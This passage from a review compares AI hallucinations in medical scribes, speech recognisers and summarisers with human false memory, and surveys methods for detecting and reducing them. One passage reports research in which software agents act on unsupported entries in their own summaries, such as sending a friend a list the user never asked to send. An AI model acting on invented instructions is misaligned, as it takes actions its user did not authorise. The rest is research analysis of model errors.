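If gaps in the evidence cause insertions, models should insert less when the source contains everything they need. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) seems to fit this prediction. American doctors often need an insurer's approval before a treatment, which they request in a letter explaining why the patient needs it. Awan and Raza made up 45 patients and had three commercial models write a letter for each. The models received the patient's age, sex, insurance plan, diagnosis and requested treatment, along with a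 full history of earlier treatments with doses and results. The researchers found no clinical hallucinations in the 135 letters.

The result is weaker than it first appears because Awan and Raza compared only five letters with the source in detail by hand. If 45% of all letters contained a hallucination, a sample of five would still have none about 5% of the time. They scored the full set with a program that looked for matching text, then corrected by hand the scores that were unfairly low. They did not check systematically for scores that were too high.

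The models also apparently added billing codes to 45 of the letters, because the prompt as Awan and Raza describe it included none. Their check for hallucinations covered diagnosis codes but not billing codes, so the absence of clinical hallucinations doesn't rule out inserted content. Some or all of the billing codes may have been correct, since a model can learn them in training, but even correct ones would be extrinsic in Maynez and colleagues' sense. An incorrect one could delay a claim.

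Even so, the contrast with the scribes would be expected if complete information leaves less to fill in. Without a recording, for example, unclear audio can't cause a patient's name to be transcribed as a chemotherapy drug. But the two studies used different models, tasks and checks, so the contrast doesn't prove that completeness made the difference. Awan and Raza warn that the risk is probably higher with incomplete records. They could have tested this by deleting one fact at a time from the same 45 cases and checking whether the models replaced it.

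### What patients noticed

Audits with actors can't show what reaches real medical records. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). People chose whether to respond, so the accounts don't give an error rate. One person found a letter more accurate than previous ones, while several others reported mistakes that their doctors had missed. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes.

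Patients can report only the errors they see, and many don't know that a scribe was used. Healthwatch also commissioned a survey of 4,039 adults, in which nearly 90% of those who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of any scribe, either because the doctor hadn't used one or because nobody had told them.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a clear insertion, based on a report in the Guardian. An AI scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant, when the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. "Continue" followed by a common medication is a very ordinary entry in a treatment plan, so the scribe may have filled in a template. However, the account doesn't include the conversation, so nobody can check what input the scribe had.

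In the best-known case, a patient's scan result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", so the summary gave her a diagnosis she didn't have. This is an omission by the definitions in these studies, but it affects the reader in the same way as an invented diagnosis. "Null demyelination" is also an unusual phrase, and a model that favours common wording might be more likely to drop "null" from it than to drop "no" from "no fever".

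The patient works in healthcare and recognised that the diagnosis was wrong. According to the Guardian's account, which appears in an online discussion of *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), the hospital corrected the record only after she questioned it. Staff described the mistake to her as a typo. She told Healthwatch that it was "a very traumatising experience to be given an incorrect diagnosis because of AI".

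## How far model insertions resemble human memory errors

A student who reads about a visit to the doctor may later recall an examination that the story never mentioned, and an AI scribe may write up an examination that never happened. The errors look alike, but different systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. Showing that the errors have the same kind of cause is much harder than showing that models and people make the same errors under similar conditions.

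| Effect in people | Tests on models | Same outcome? | Same mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add what is typical | Word lists, stories, transcripts and notes | Often | Partly |
| They add more as evidence weakens | Word lists, stories, noise and silence | Often, but silence is an exception | Partly |
| Additions seem as real as memories | Mostly indirect | In how the output reads | Probably not |
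| Instructions to be accurate help but don't stop additions | Few | Mixed | Unknown |
| They remember surprising events well | Hardly any | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Retellings get shorter and more conventional | Chains of up to 100 steps | Shorter, but not clearly more conventional | Partly |

### Word lists

The most direct tests use word lists such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", which lead people to falsely remember hearing "sleep". In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open language models twelve such lists in one message. They then tested each model on 168 words, asking one at a time whether the word had been on a list.

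| Model | Errors on missing words | Errors on unrelated new words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 0% | 0% |

People accept the words missing from these lists about 70% of the time, but the three larger models almost never did. The smallest Qwen model often accepted them, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so only the smaller Gemma and Llama models showed anything like the human effect.

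GPT-4.1 showed a weak version of the human effect. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave it 120 words from eight lists. It recognised all the words it had seen, but also accepted 11.4% of the missing words and 5.3% of other new words. Cao and colleagues call this result highly consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, but Roediger and McDermott's students accepted 84% of missing words and 2% of unrelated ones. Eight lists have only eight missing words, so the gap between 11.4% and 5.3% amounts to about half a word per test. Two smaller open models, from Mistral and Meta, rejected every missing word.

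### A list in the input is not a fading memory

A language model's input stays available while the model answers. When GPT-4.1 is asked about "sleep", its attention heads can still draw on any of the 120 words, exactly as they were given. A student who heard the words minutes earlier has only what they remember, so the model is more like a student who takes the test with the list in hand.

In one condition, Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do arithmetic between the list and the test, which would weaken people's memory of the list. The model still recognised every word, because the arithmetic did not change the list.

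The language models had strong evidence, and Bayes' rule predicts few errors in that case, whatever the prior. Their low error rates therefore don't rule out a tendency to fill gaps. De Langis and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that these models encode information far more reliably than human short-term memory does, and they call the comparison with people "inherently flawed".

Evidence can become harder to use even when it stays intact. Cao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 study invented objects paired with invented locations, then judge the studied pairs and new combinations of the same items. When each object had one location, the model accepted 16.9% of the new combinations. With 20 locations per object, it accepted 52.5%, while still recognising nearly all the studied pairs. False acceptances also rose during the test, from 12.7% to 64.9%, as questions and answers accumulated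 in the input.

This resembles the way Bower and colleagues' students mixed up similar stories. But the names were arbitrary, so no general knowledge could have favoured one location over another. The errors came from interference between similar items, not expectation. Cao and colleagues also warn that theories of memory with incompatible assumptions can predict the same behaviour, so similar behaviour doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

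Barman and colleagues tested a system that has no exact list to check words against. It uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into 1,024 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted a word as recognised if its similarity to the studied words passed a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.82, which no unrelated word passed, but 58.3% of the related words missing from the studied list did. They compare this with a human rate of about 55%.

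The figures of 58.3% and 55% are less close than they look. Barman and colleagues used 24 lists, so 58.3% is 14 missing words, and one fewer would have given 54.2%. The rate also depends on their threshold, which they didn't choose to match people. If they had allowed the 2% of unrelated words that people accept, more missing words would probably have passed. The 55% appears to be the share of lists for which Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the missing word when recalling the list. A threshold test is more like recognition, where the students' rates were between 72% and 84%.

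The finding that missing words passed more often than unrelated ones is more robust, because it held across a wide range of thresholds. Barman and colleagues conclude that human and artificial memory fail for the same reason, since any system that organises items by meaning and retrieves them by similarity will confuse items with similar meanings. The larger language models are evidence against the strong version of that claim, because they also represent related words in similar ways, yet they reject "sleep" when the exact list is available. Similarity seems to cause the error mainly when nothing more precise can correct it, which is close to fuzzy-trace theory's account of human memory.

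### Models that keep only the gist

For a fair comparison with memory, a model has to lose the original. Spens and Burgess (2024) built one that does in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*. Consolidation is the gradual process that turns new memories into lasting ones. In their simulation it works as follows:

1. One network, standing for the hippocampus, stores each event after a single exposure.
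2. It replays the stored events to a second network, which learns to rebuild them from a compressed description.
3. The second network gets good at this by learning what the events have in common.
4. When it rebuilds an event, it therefore pulls the result towards the typical case. Handwritten digits, for example, came back looking more like other examples of the same digit.

A fuller version stores the familiar parts of an event as concepts and keeps surprising details separately. Spens and Burgess first trained it on simple stories, where it learned what words tend to occur together, and then gave it the word lists. It often recalled the missing word, and did so more often for longer lists, as people do.

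Psychological theories describe why remembering the gist of something might produce false details. Spens and Burgess's model adds a working procedure in which the knowledge that makes storage efficient also causes the errors. They designed the model to explain human memory, so its success shows that such a process could produce these errors, but not that the brain or a speech recogniser works this way.

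Their follow-up, *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026), uses a language model, Mistral 7B. It reduces a story to a single vector for the gist, with or without a few surprising phrases. In one story, Jane oversleeps on her first day in a new job and arrives an hour late. Given only the gist, Mistral kept the oversleeping but added that she had trouble finding the office and got lost. With neither the gist nor any training on the story, it attributed her lateness to a traffic delay.

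Spens and Burgess could also control what the model learned beforehand, which nobody can do with people. They trained separate copies of Mistral on 1,000 Wikipedia articles each, about health, sport, politics, nature or the universe, and then trained all of them on "The War of the Ghosts". In one retelling by the health version, a doctor bandages the wounded man, while in one by the sport version the men play football. The story was the same each time, so the difference must come from the earlier training. This is the best evidence that a language model's additions can follow its learned expectations. These examples used fairly random word choice. Less randomness produced fewer new words, but some distortion remained even when the model always chose the most probable token.

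Another test cut stories off before the end. One stops while Jake is playing at an audition for a band, and in Mistral's version the band accepts him. Similarly, people tend to remember a film that stops early as continuing past that point. This may be the closest human parallel to a recogniser that keeps producing text after the speaker has stopped, although the recogniser still has the recording and Mistral had only a gist.

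Spens and Burgess say they are not arguing that language models mirror the brain. Speech products also differ from their set-up. A summariser has the whole transcript in its input, as GPT-4.1 had the word lists, so when it invents an examination, it is filling a gap that was already in the transcript rather than forgetting something.

### Confidence, instructions and surprises

People often report false memories with the same conviction as true ones. Similarly, the text that models insert reads as well as the text around it. However, GPT-4.1's internal odds separated true items from false ones better than its answers did. With 20 locations per object, its odds of having seen an object-location pair were typically about 4,000 to 1 for real pairs and about even for false combinations, though some false ones scored far higher. A plain "yes" doesn't show this difference. In people, even the sense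 of remembering is often the same for true and false memories.

Instructions to be accurate greatly reduced people's additions to stories but didn't stop them writing down missing words. Whisper can't usefully be compared here because it isn't trained to follow instructions. The evidence for language models is mixed. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that restrictive prompts reduced distortion when a model translated a text back and forth many times. But in a pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), more elaborate instructions did not bring summaries of scientific abstracts closer to the originals in meaning, and one set made them slightly worse. The pilot is a weak test because it measured similarity rather than unsupported statements. People can respond to an instruction to be accurate by leaving out what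 they are unsure of, but neither study shows whether models do that or simply copy more of the original wording.

People and models seem to differ most in how they handle surprising events. Bower and colleagues' students remembered mishaps, such as a menu in French, better than routine actions. Speech recognisers often do badly with the unexpected, as when Whisper wrote "white rice" for "white lice". People also mishear words, so summaries are a fairer comparison with memory. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that when a language model condenses a text, exact numbers and exceptions to general rules are lost first. The students also forgot details that made no difference to the story, so a proper test would put a mishap that matters into a consultation and check whether the summary keeps it more often than a routine step. The Spens and Burgess models keep surprises, but only because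 their designers made them store whatever they predict poorly.

### Retelling by machine

Bartlett passed stories from person to person, and researchers can do the same with models by making each output the next input. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100 chains of 100 steps each on a 195-word news article, asking Gemini 3.0 Flash for the important parts at each step. On average, 8.8 of 26 facts in the article survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the number of surviving facts hardly changed after that. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared. Human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

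Human retellings also get shorter, but this study provides little evidence about insertions. It checked only which original facts survived, so it could not detect new ones, and its instruction invited the model to leave things out.

Mohamed and colleagues' chains do contain insertions. In one, Llama 3.1 translated a news item into Thai and back 100 times. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined. By the fiftieth, the bus was getting compensation and there had been an explosion, and by the hundredth, the compensation went to a small car. Bartlett's readers made a strange story more ordinary, but this chain did the opposite. It's a single example, but across the news articles, factual accuracy fell about four times as fast through Thai as through French. That points to accumulating translation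 errors more than to a pull towards the typical.

Medical notes changed less over five rounds of rewording in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026). A program that used the notes to predict whether patients would return to hospital did about as well as before, but one that assigned diagnosis codes got steadily worse, which suggests that the notes were losing fine detail. People seem to distort the main point as well. When Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) had online workers summarise medical papers in a chain for *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, the conclusion was distorted most.

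People and models both drift in such chains partly because each step has only the previous version to work from. *MaxIM* (2026) formalises this for a summariser that keeps updating its own summary. Any detail the summariser omits is lost unless it comes up again. The paper also argues that if training rewards a summary only for helping to predict some later answer, the model can succeed by writing plausible text from its prior. This argument applies only to summarisers trained that way.

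The study closest to medical practice is *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026), which used hospital records from 300 patients. One model added a possible diagnosis that was absent from the patient's record, worded as unresolved, and other models summarised the patient's stay. The main model under test included the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Schema theory predicts a difference in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clinician who checked 24 of the planted diagnoses judged that only 14 were truly unsupported.

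The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed. They therefore kept the expressions of doubt that Gemini's chains lost, perhaps because there was only one step. Liu and colleagues did not test repeated rounds, but they found that filling half the record with AI-written summaries, rather than snippets copied from human notes, lowered the rated accuracy of the next summary by 0.47 points on a five-point scale. Having a model merely reword the copied notes did not reduce how closely the summary matched the doctor's version, so the harm came from what the AI summaries contained.

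In the diagnosis test, the second model repeated a diagnosis already in its source, so by the usual definition it inserted nothing. But the patient's record still ends up with a diagnosis that no doctor made, and each repetition makes its origin harder to find.

### Where the comparison fails

Whisper can transcribe silence as stock subtitle phrases, an error with no good human parallel. Warren's listeners noticed when a speech sound was replaced with silence, but Whisper is more likely to produce these phrases over silence than over noise. If mismatched captions in its training data are the cause, Whisper learned a false association between silence and those phrases rather than general knowledge about what people say.

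Another difference is looping. Whisper seems to get stuck repeating a phrase when its decoder is no longer aligned with the recording, but nobody in the memory experiments did this.

Invented names, such as the scribe's "Gemzar", only partly resemble human memory errors. The additions in Bower and colleagues' experiment were things that nearly everyone would expect at the doctor's, but no particular name is expected for a stranger. A schema can therefore explain why the scribe inserted a name, but not which name it inserted.

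The last difference is source monitoring. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied software agents that summarise their own work when their input gets too long. Almost all the exact identifiers in these summaries came from the record, but up to 67.7% of the tasks listed as unfinished had no source in it. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title on it. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the step that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted by the record.

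This error resembles a person mistaking an inference for a memory, but its cause is different. People have clues to where a memory came from and sometimes misjudge them. In the agent's summary, recorded facts and guesses both appear as plain sentences, with nothing to distinguish them. Min and Chen had to add a separate program that compares each entry with the record. GPT-4.1's odds for real and false pairs come closer to source monitoring, but the pairs were still in the model's input. No study has shown that a recogniser or summariser reliably tracks which details came from its input and which from its training.

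### Is the behaviour schema-driven?

Spens and Burgess describe schemas as priors for reconstructing a certain kind of thing, such as an office that should contain desks and chairs. By this modest definition, a model that has learned what medical notes contain has a schema. The term also implies a testable prediction that changing what a model has learned will change what it adds. The doctor and the football match added to "The War of the Ghosts" support this prediction. The term also fits the peanut-butter recipe and the telephone call that became a physical examination, because both follow the pattern of an occasion and not just the frequency of a phrase.

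One objection to explaining insertions by schemas is that many have simpler explanations. A common phrase, a mismatched caption or a decoder that has lost alignment with the audio can explain "thank you", "thanks for watching" and most loops. "Schema" is also easy to apply after the fact, since almost any plausible insertion fits some occasion. The term also implies a theory of memory, but a recogniser still has the recording and a summariser still has the transcript, so forgetting does not explain their insertions.

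"Schema-driven" is a fair description of insertions that fit the context, if it refers to the learned knowledge behind them rather than to a human process of remembering. It fits poorly when models produce stock phrases during silence or repeat text in loops. No decisive test has yet shown whether even the narrower sense applies to speech recognisers. Researchers could place the same inaudible stretch of audio in a cooking interview, an earnings call and a medical consultation, and check whether the invented words change with the setting.

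## Tests of methods that detect inserted content

Methods for detecting inserted content differ mainly in what they can consult besides the doubtful words themselves.

| What the detector consults | How it works | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|
| A correct reference transcript | Measures how the output differs from the reference | Comparing recognisers, labelling training examples |
| The output text alone | Looks for odd, repetitive or unusually dense text | Anywhere |
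| The model's internal states | Learns which patterns accompany insertions | Where the operator runs the model |
| The recording, or the transcript behind a summary | Transcribes the recording again, or checks each claim | Where someone has kept the source |

A correct reference doesn't exist in live use, because anyone who had one would not need the recogniser.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose 10 of 100 clips contain an insertion. A detector flags 12 clips and is right about 6 of them. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 6/12 or 50%. Its recall, the share of insertions it finds, is 6/10 or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

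F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 54.5%

Accuracy is misleading when insertions are rare. This detector makes ten mistakes (four misses and six false alarms), so it classifies 90% of the clips correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would have the same accuracy.

The main test for recognisers is HALAS, the set of difficult earnings-call clips that annotators checked by ear. Barański and colleagues used it to test detectors on the output of Whisper large-v3. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested further methods on the same data in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*.

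| Detector | Needs a reference? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence signals | No | 23.6% |
| Measures of the output text, combined | No | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 41.6% |
| Classifier on one decoder layer | No | 53.1% |
| Classifier on three decoder layers | No | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with extra guidance | Yes | 58.7% |
| Classifier on the whole decoding sequence | No | 62.1% |
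| Text measures including comparison with a reference | Yes | 62.8% |
| The previous two combined | Yes | 68.3% |

Judging from the published figures, only about 110 of the test clips contained an insertion, so a difference of two or three points between detectors could easily be due to chance.

Precision would probably be much lower in everyday use. The three-layer classifier found 58.5% of the insertions, and its other figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the remaining clips. If 1% of 10,000 everyday clips contained an insertion, at those rates it would find about 58 of the 100 insertions and raise about 860 false alarms, so about one flag in sixteen would be right. Clearer speech should cause fewer false alarms, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6% before half the flags were right.

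### Comparing the output with a reference

The simplest detectors use a single measure, such as word error rate or similarity in meaning, and flag clips where the output is far from the reference. Barański and colleagues scored these measures by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a measure places the output for a random clip with an insertion further from its reference than the output for a random clip without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the measures reached 0.7 to 0.8 across the seven recognisers. No single measure can do much better, because a mishearing also moves the output away from the reference.

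A classifier that combined the measures scored about the same when trained on output from six other recognisers (0.828) as when trained on output from the one being tested (0.829). Insertions from different recognisers therefore look much alike in the text, and this kind of detector could be useful for a product whose developers publish nothing about it.

Another approach is to give a language model both texts and ask whether the difference is a hallucination, as Atwany and colleagues did in their comparison of 20 models. With their prompt, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 62.6% on HALAS but a precision of only 30.1%, so it flagged about twice as many clips as contained an insertion. If it performs similarly on other speech, some of the hallucination rates in that comparison are too high. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged fewer clips, with a precision of 50.0% and a recall of 35.7%. Its accuracy was 84.5%,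 the same as that of a detector that flags nothing.

These models are old and small. Jasiński and colleagues got an F1 of 49.3% from Gemini 3.0 Flash, 56.2% after adding a list of phrases that Whisper often inserts, and 58.7% after also adding ten examples. Most of the improvement came from telling the model what Whisper's errors look like, but this helped little without a correct reference text for comparison, and F1 fell to 32.8% when they removed it.

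SHALLOW, a benchmark from Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, gives a recogniser four scores instead of one. They cover invented or wrong words, differences in sound, damaged grammar and changed meaning. The score for words is a weighted sum:

lexical score = 0.5 × share inserted + 0.3 × share substituted + 0.2 × share deleted

To test the scores, Koudounas and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,050 pairs of sentences with known kinds of error. In one pair, the second sentence adds "with magical stones" to "They are playing chess outside". Three of its eight words are inserted, so the lexical score is 0.5 × 3/8, or 0.19. But a harmless paraphrase, "They came over to eat with us" for "They joined us for dinner", scores higher, at 0.38. The score for meaning correctly ranks the insertion (0.29) above the paraphrase (0.17), although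 replacing "painted" with "destroyed" in a sentence about a fence scores 0.66.

None of SHALLOW's four scores isolates inserted content. Averaged over the benchmark's recordings, Canary has a better lexical score than Whisper large-v3 (5.43 versus 6.74 on a scale of 100, where lower is better), but the HALAS annotators found insertions in more of Canary's transcripts. The two results don't contradict each other, because the recordings differ, but a good SHALLOW score doesn't guarantee that a recogniser rarely invents text. The benchmark is better suited to describing a recogniser's mix of errors.

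### Reading the output text alone

A program could detect insertions from the transcript alone if they were odd or clumsy. Barański and colleagues tried this with perplexity, here a measure of how improbable a text is according to GPT-2, an early language model. The AUC was no more than 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, so the inserted text is nearly as fluent as the rest. This supports the fourth prediction, that insertions pass simple checks. Frieske and Shi define a hallucination as text that is fluent but unconnected with what the speaker said, and a program can't detect that lack of connection from the transcript alone.

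Jasiński and colleagues found that the number of characters transcribed per second of audio was the best way to detect insertions by Whisper large-v3 without using the model's internals or a reference transcript (AUC 0.68). A recogniser that writes a full sentence for half a second of sound has probably invented some of it. Checking for repetition worked no better than chance (0.50), because very few of the clips contained loops. Searching for phrases that Whisper often inserts worked only slightly better (0.54), since people also say phrases such as "thank you". The same list of phrases reached 0.78 when a reference transcript was used to exclude those that people had really said.

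### Looking inside the model

A classifier that used Whisper's own warning signs (the average token probability, the repetitiveness of the text and the no-speech probability) had an F1 of only 23.6%. Aparin and colleagues point out that invented text on non-speech audio often passes the built-in filter because it has a high token probability and a low no-speech probability.

The decoder's internal states are more informative. Glazer and colleagues found that these states differ clearly between speech and non-speech, even when Whisper writes confident text for both, and used them to predict hallucinations. Barański and colleagues repeated this method by training a simple classifier on the HALAS labels, using the values in layer 21 of the decoder when it ends the transcript. This classifier had an F1 of 53.1%. Another that combined layers 2, 13 and 23 raised recall from 49.1% to 58.5% but lowered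 precision.

The same classifiers had F1 scores of 72.4% and 77.3% on read speech with added noise or silence, which Barański and colleagues take as evidence that they work on other material. They do seem to, but the scores exaggerate the improvement, because F1 rises when insertions are more common, even if the detector is no better. The published figures imply that about 46% of these clips contained an insertion, compared with about 15% in the HALAS test. A detector that flagged every clip would score 63% on these clips and 26% on the HALAS test. The three-layer classifier's false alarm rate was higher on the added-noise clips, at about 14%.

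Jasiński and colleagues built a detector that uses the states from every step of writing, not just the last. They report an F1 of 65.5% in one place and conclude that the detector beats the best text classifier. But that figure matches their cross-validation results. On the separate test clips, the detector scored 62.1%, about level with the text classifier's 62.8%. The detector is still more useful because it reaches that score without a reference. Combining the two raised F1 to 68.3%, but the combination needs a reference.

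The length of an insertion had the most effect on whether the detectors caught it. Of the insertions, 39% were caught by all three detectors (the text classifier, the language model and the internal-state classifier), and these were mostly invented phrases of several words. The 12% that all three missed were almost always a single small word such as "was" or "the". A fluent invented recipe should therefore be easier to detect than an extra "the", and it is also more likely to mislead someone.

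Aparin and colleagues applied a simple classifier to Whisper's encoder instead. It could separate non-speech clips that would get past Whisper's filter from those that would not, and it worked better on the deeper layers. Such a detector could act before any text appears, but this one was trained only on non-speech audio, so it hasn't been shown to find an invented sentence in the middle of a conversation.

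For speech language models, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* describes a detector that uses attention. For each attention head, it measures four things:

- how attention divides between the audio and the text already written
- how similar the attention to the audio is from one token to the next
- how widely attention spreads over the audio
- how widely it spreads over the text.

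In normal transcription, some heads move steadily along the recording as the text advances. During a hallucination they may stay near its beginning.

On European Parliament speeches, the kind of speech it was trained on, the detector reached an F1 of 64% for Voxtral, compared with 42% for the model's average uncertainty about each token. The gain for Qwen2-Audio was smaller, from 50% to 56%. On phone calls, the Qwen2-Audio detector flagged 67% to 79% of utterances, although only about 21% were labelled as hallucinations. It scored at most 45% there, compared with 58% for average uncertainty. The detector still ranked the calls fairly well, so the main problem was that its threshold had been set on formal speech. Detectors trained on transcription failed almost completely on speech translation, flagging 84% to 90% of the output when 5% counted as hallucinated.

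All the detection scores for transcription depend on automatic labels, which are based partly on SHALLOW's score for meaning. These labels miss more than half of the hallucinations people find, so a detector that correctly flags a subtle hallucination may count as wrong. The detectors may also have learned to recognise bad transcripts in general rather than hallucinations specifically.

Classifiers that judge a transcript by the process that produced it, such as where attention went, are the closest that speech models come to source monitoring, in which people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. Whisper's decoder evidently contains some information about whether words came from the sound, but extracting it takes a separate program trained on people's judgements, and nothing makes the decoder act on it. The classifier's judgements are also unreliable, as people's judgements about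 their memories are. Other detectors check the output against the recording or a transcript, which a person with only a memory can't do.

### Transcribing the recording again

A user without access to a model's internal states can transcribe the recording twice and compare the transcripts, as Koenecke and colleagues did, but will miss any insertion that is the same in both. In HALAS, ten phrases account for 59% of Whisper large-v3's insertions, which suggests that this could happen often, but HALAS doesn't show how often the same phrase recurs on the same clip. Turning randomness off makes the comparison less effective, because even a long invention is then likely to recur word for word.

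A second recogniser is a better check if it makes different mistakes. Another version of Whisper is a poor choice for checking Whisper. When Barański and colleagues compared how often each model inserted each phrase, three Whisper versions had similarities above 0.84, where 1 means identical. Disagreement between recognisers also does not prove that one of them inserted content. The HALAS clips are those on which seven recognisers disagreed most, but Whisper large-v3 inserted content in fewer than a quarter of them. The rest of the disagreement must have come from mishearings, omissions and other models' errors.

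### Checking a summary against its transcript

A program can check a summary by splitting it into sentences or single claims and looking for support for each in the transcript. This check can't detect words that the speech recogniser invented, because those are in the transcript too. The result also depends on what counts as support. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, allowing reasonable clinical inference cut the measured rate of unsupported content to about a quarter.

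Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a checker that also controls how much it misses. GPT-5-mini rates each sentence of a summary five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and CARE averages the ratings and flags every sentence at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use summaries whose unsupported sentences are already labelled. They aim for a chance of at most 15% that a summary contains an unsupported sentence without a flag. With 100 labelled summaries, they would choose the threshold with the fewest flags that leaves at most 14 summaries with a missed sentence. (The limit is 14 and not 15 because the method allows for the next summary being a bad one.)

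CARE flagged 13.7% of the sentences in notes from medical consultations, or 3.7 per note, and caught 87.5% of the unsupported ones. Only 4.4% of all sentences were unsupported, so roughly 28% of the flags were correct. A doctor would have to check three or four flagged sentences to find one real problem, which seems a reasonable amount of work.

GPT-5 produced the labels, and it is closely related to the model doing the checking, so both may miss the same errors. But on 46 documents labelled by clinicians, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated. The 15% limit is an average for summaries like the labelled ones, and is not guaranteed for a different clinic or an unusual patient.

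A simpler check is to give a language model the whole note and transcript and ask it to judge the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight versions of such a judge on pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

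Insertions are easier to check than omissions because a judge can look up an added fact in the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. But the 94% is not a detection rate, since in practice a judge sees one note without the correct version beside it. On separate clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, one of the best judges found 51.3% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 10%. Those errors were all substitutions and the judge had no source document, so its rate for insertions with a transcript could well be higher.

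To detect omissions, the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This found 24.6% of notes with a planted omission at a false alarm rate of 2.7%, better than any of the eight judges did at a tolerable false alarm rate. But the method can reward insertions, because it counts the transcript facts a note covers and doesn't check whether the rest of the note is true. In ten pairs where the planted error was an invented fact, one version of the method usually scored the flawed note higher than the correct one. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the explanation is plausible. A complete check would also have to compare each claim in the note with the transcript.

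### Doctors as detectors

Fox and colleagues point out that the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. This safeguard depends on clinicians catching insertions, and the nearest measurement of how often they do concerns messages to patients. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 messages. Four of the replies contained errors, and according to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not correct them adequately.

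*For the record* (2026), a review of AI documentation, reports a far more favourable result, with human review reducing clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison. For example, a reviewer who can replay a dictation can check the note against it, while Biro's physicians had to notice that something in a plausible reply was wrong.

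The two sources also differ on omissions. The review suggests they are especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what isn't there, but in Biro's simulation, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. In a small trial of CARE with 75 reviews, clinicians working unaided found 50.4% of omissions, and reviews with CARE's help covered 79.0% without taking longer. The trial doesn't give a corresponding figure for insertions.

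Studies of AI scribes in real clinics often rely on physicians' reports. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for hallucinations and other errors. Such ratings include only the errors physicians notice, so they can't be used to calculate recall, the share of all errors that physicians catch. Researchers could estimate recall by planting a few insertions in draft notes, counting how many physicians miss, and removing those before the notes enter the record.

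Unlike the physicians in Biro's study, a doctor signing a note has the advantage of having been at the consultation. But a doctor who signs at the end of the day checks the note against memory, and the experiments on schemas suggest that this memory may contain the same routine steps that a scribe tends to add. The doctor might notice an invented allergy to aspirin, but an invented normal chest examination might seem familiar after a day of similar patients.

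## Tests of methods that reduce inserted content

Developers can try to reduce insertions by changing the input audio, the model or how it chooses words, or by editing the finished text. Most tests of these methods use clips without speech, or speech with noise added before or after it, because insertions are easy to count there. These tests are weaker evidence of whether a method reduces invented sentences in ordinary conversation.

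### Removing silence before transcription

A developer can use voice activity detection (VAD) to pass only the speech to the recogniser. Barański and colleagues compared this with other fixes. As in their earlier test, they added non-speech sounds to recordings of read sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly, but they used new sounds. The table gives the results for sounds that did not overlap the speech.

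| Fix | Files with a detected insertion | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
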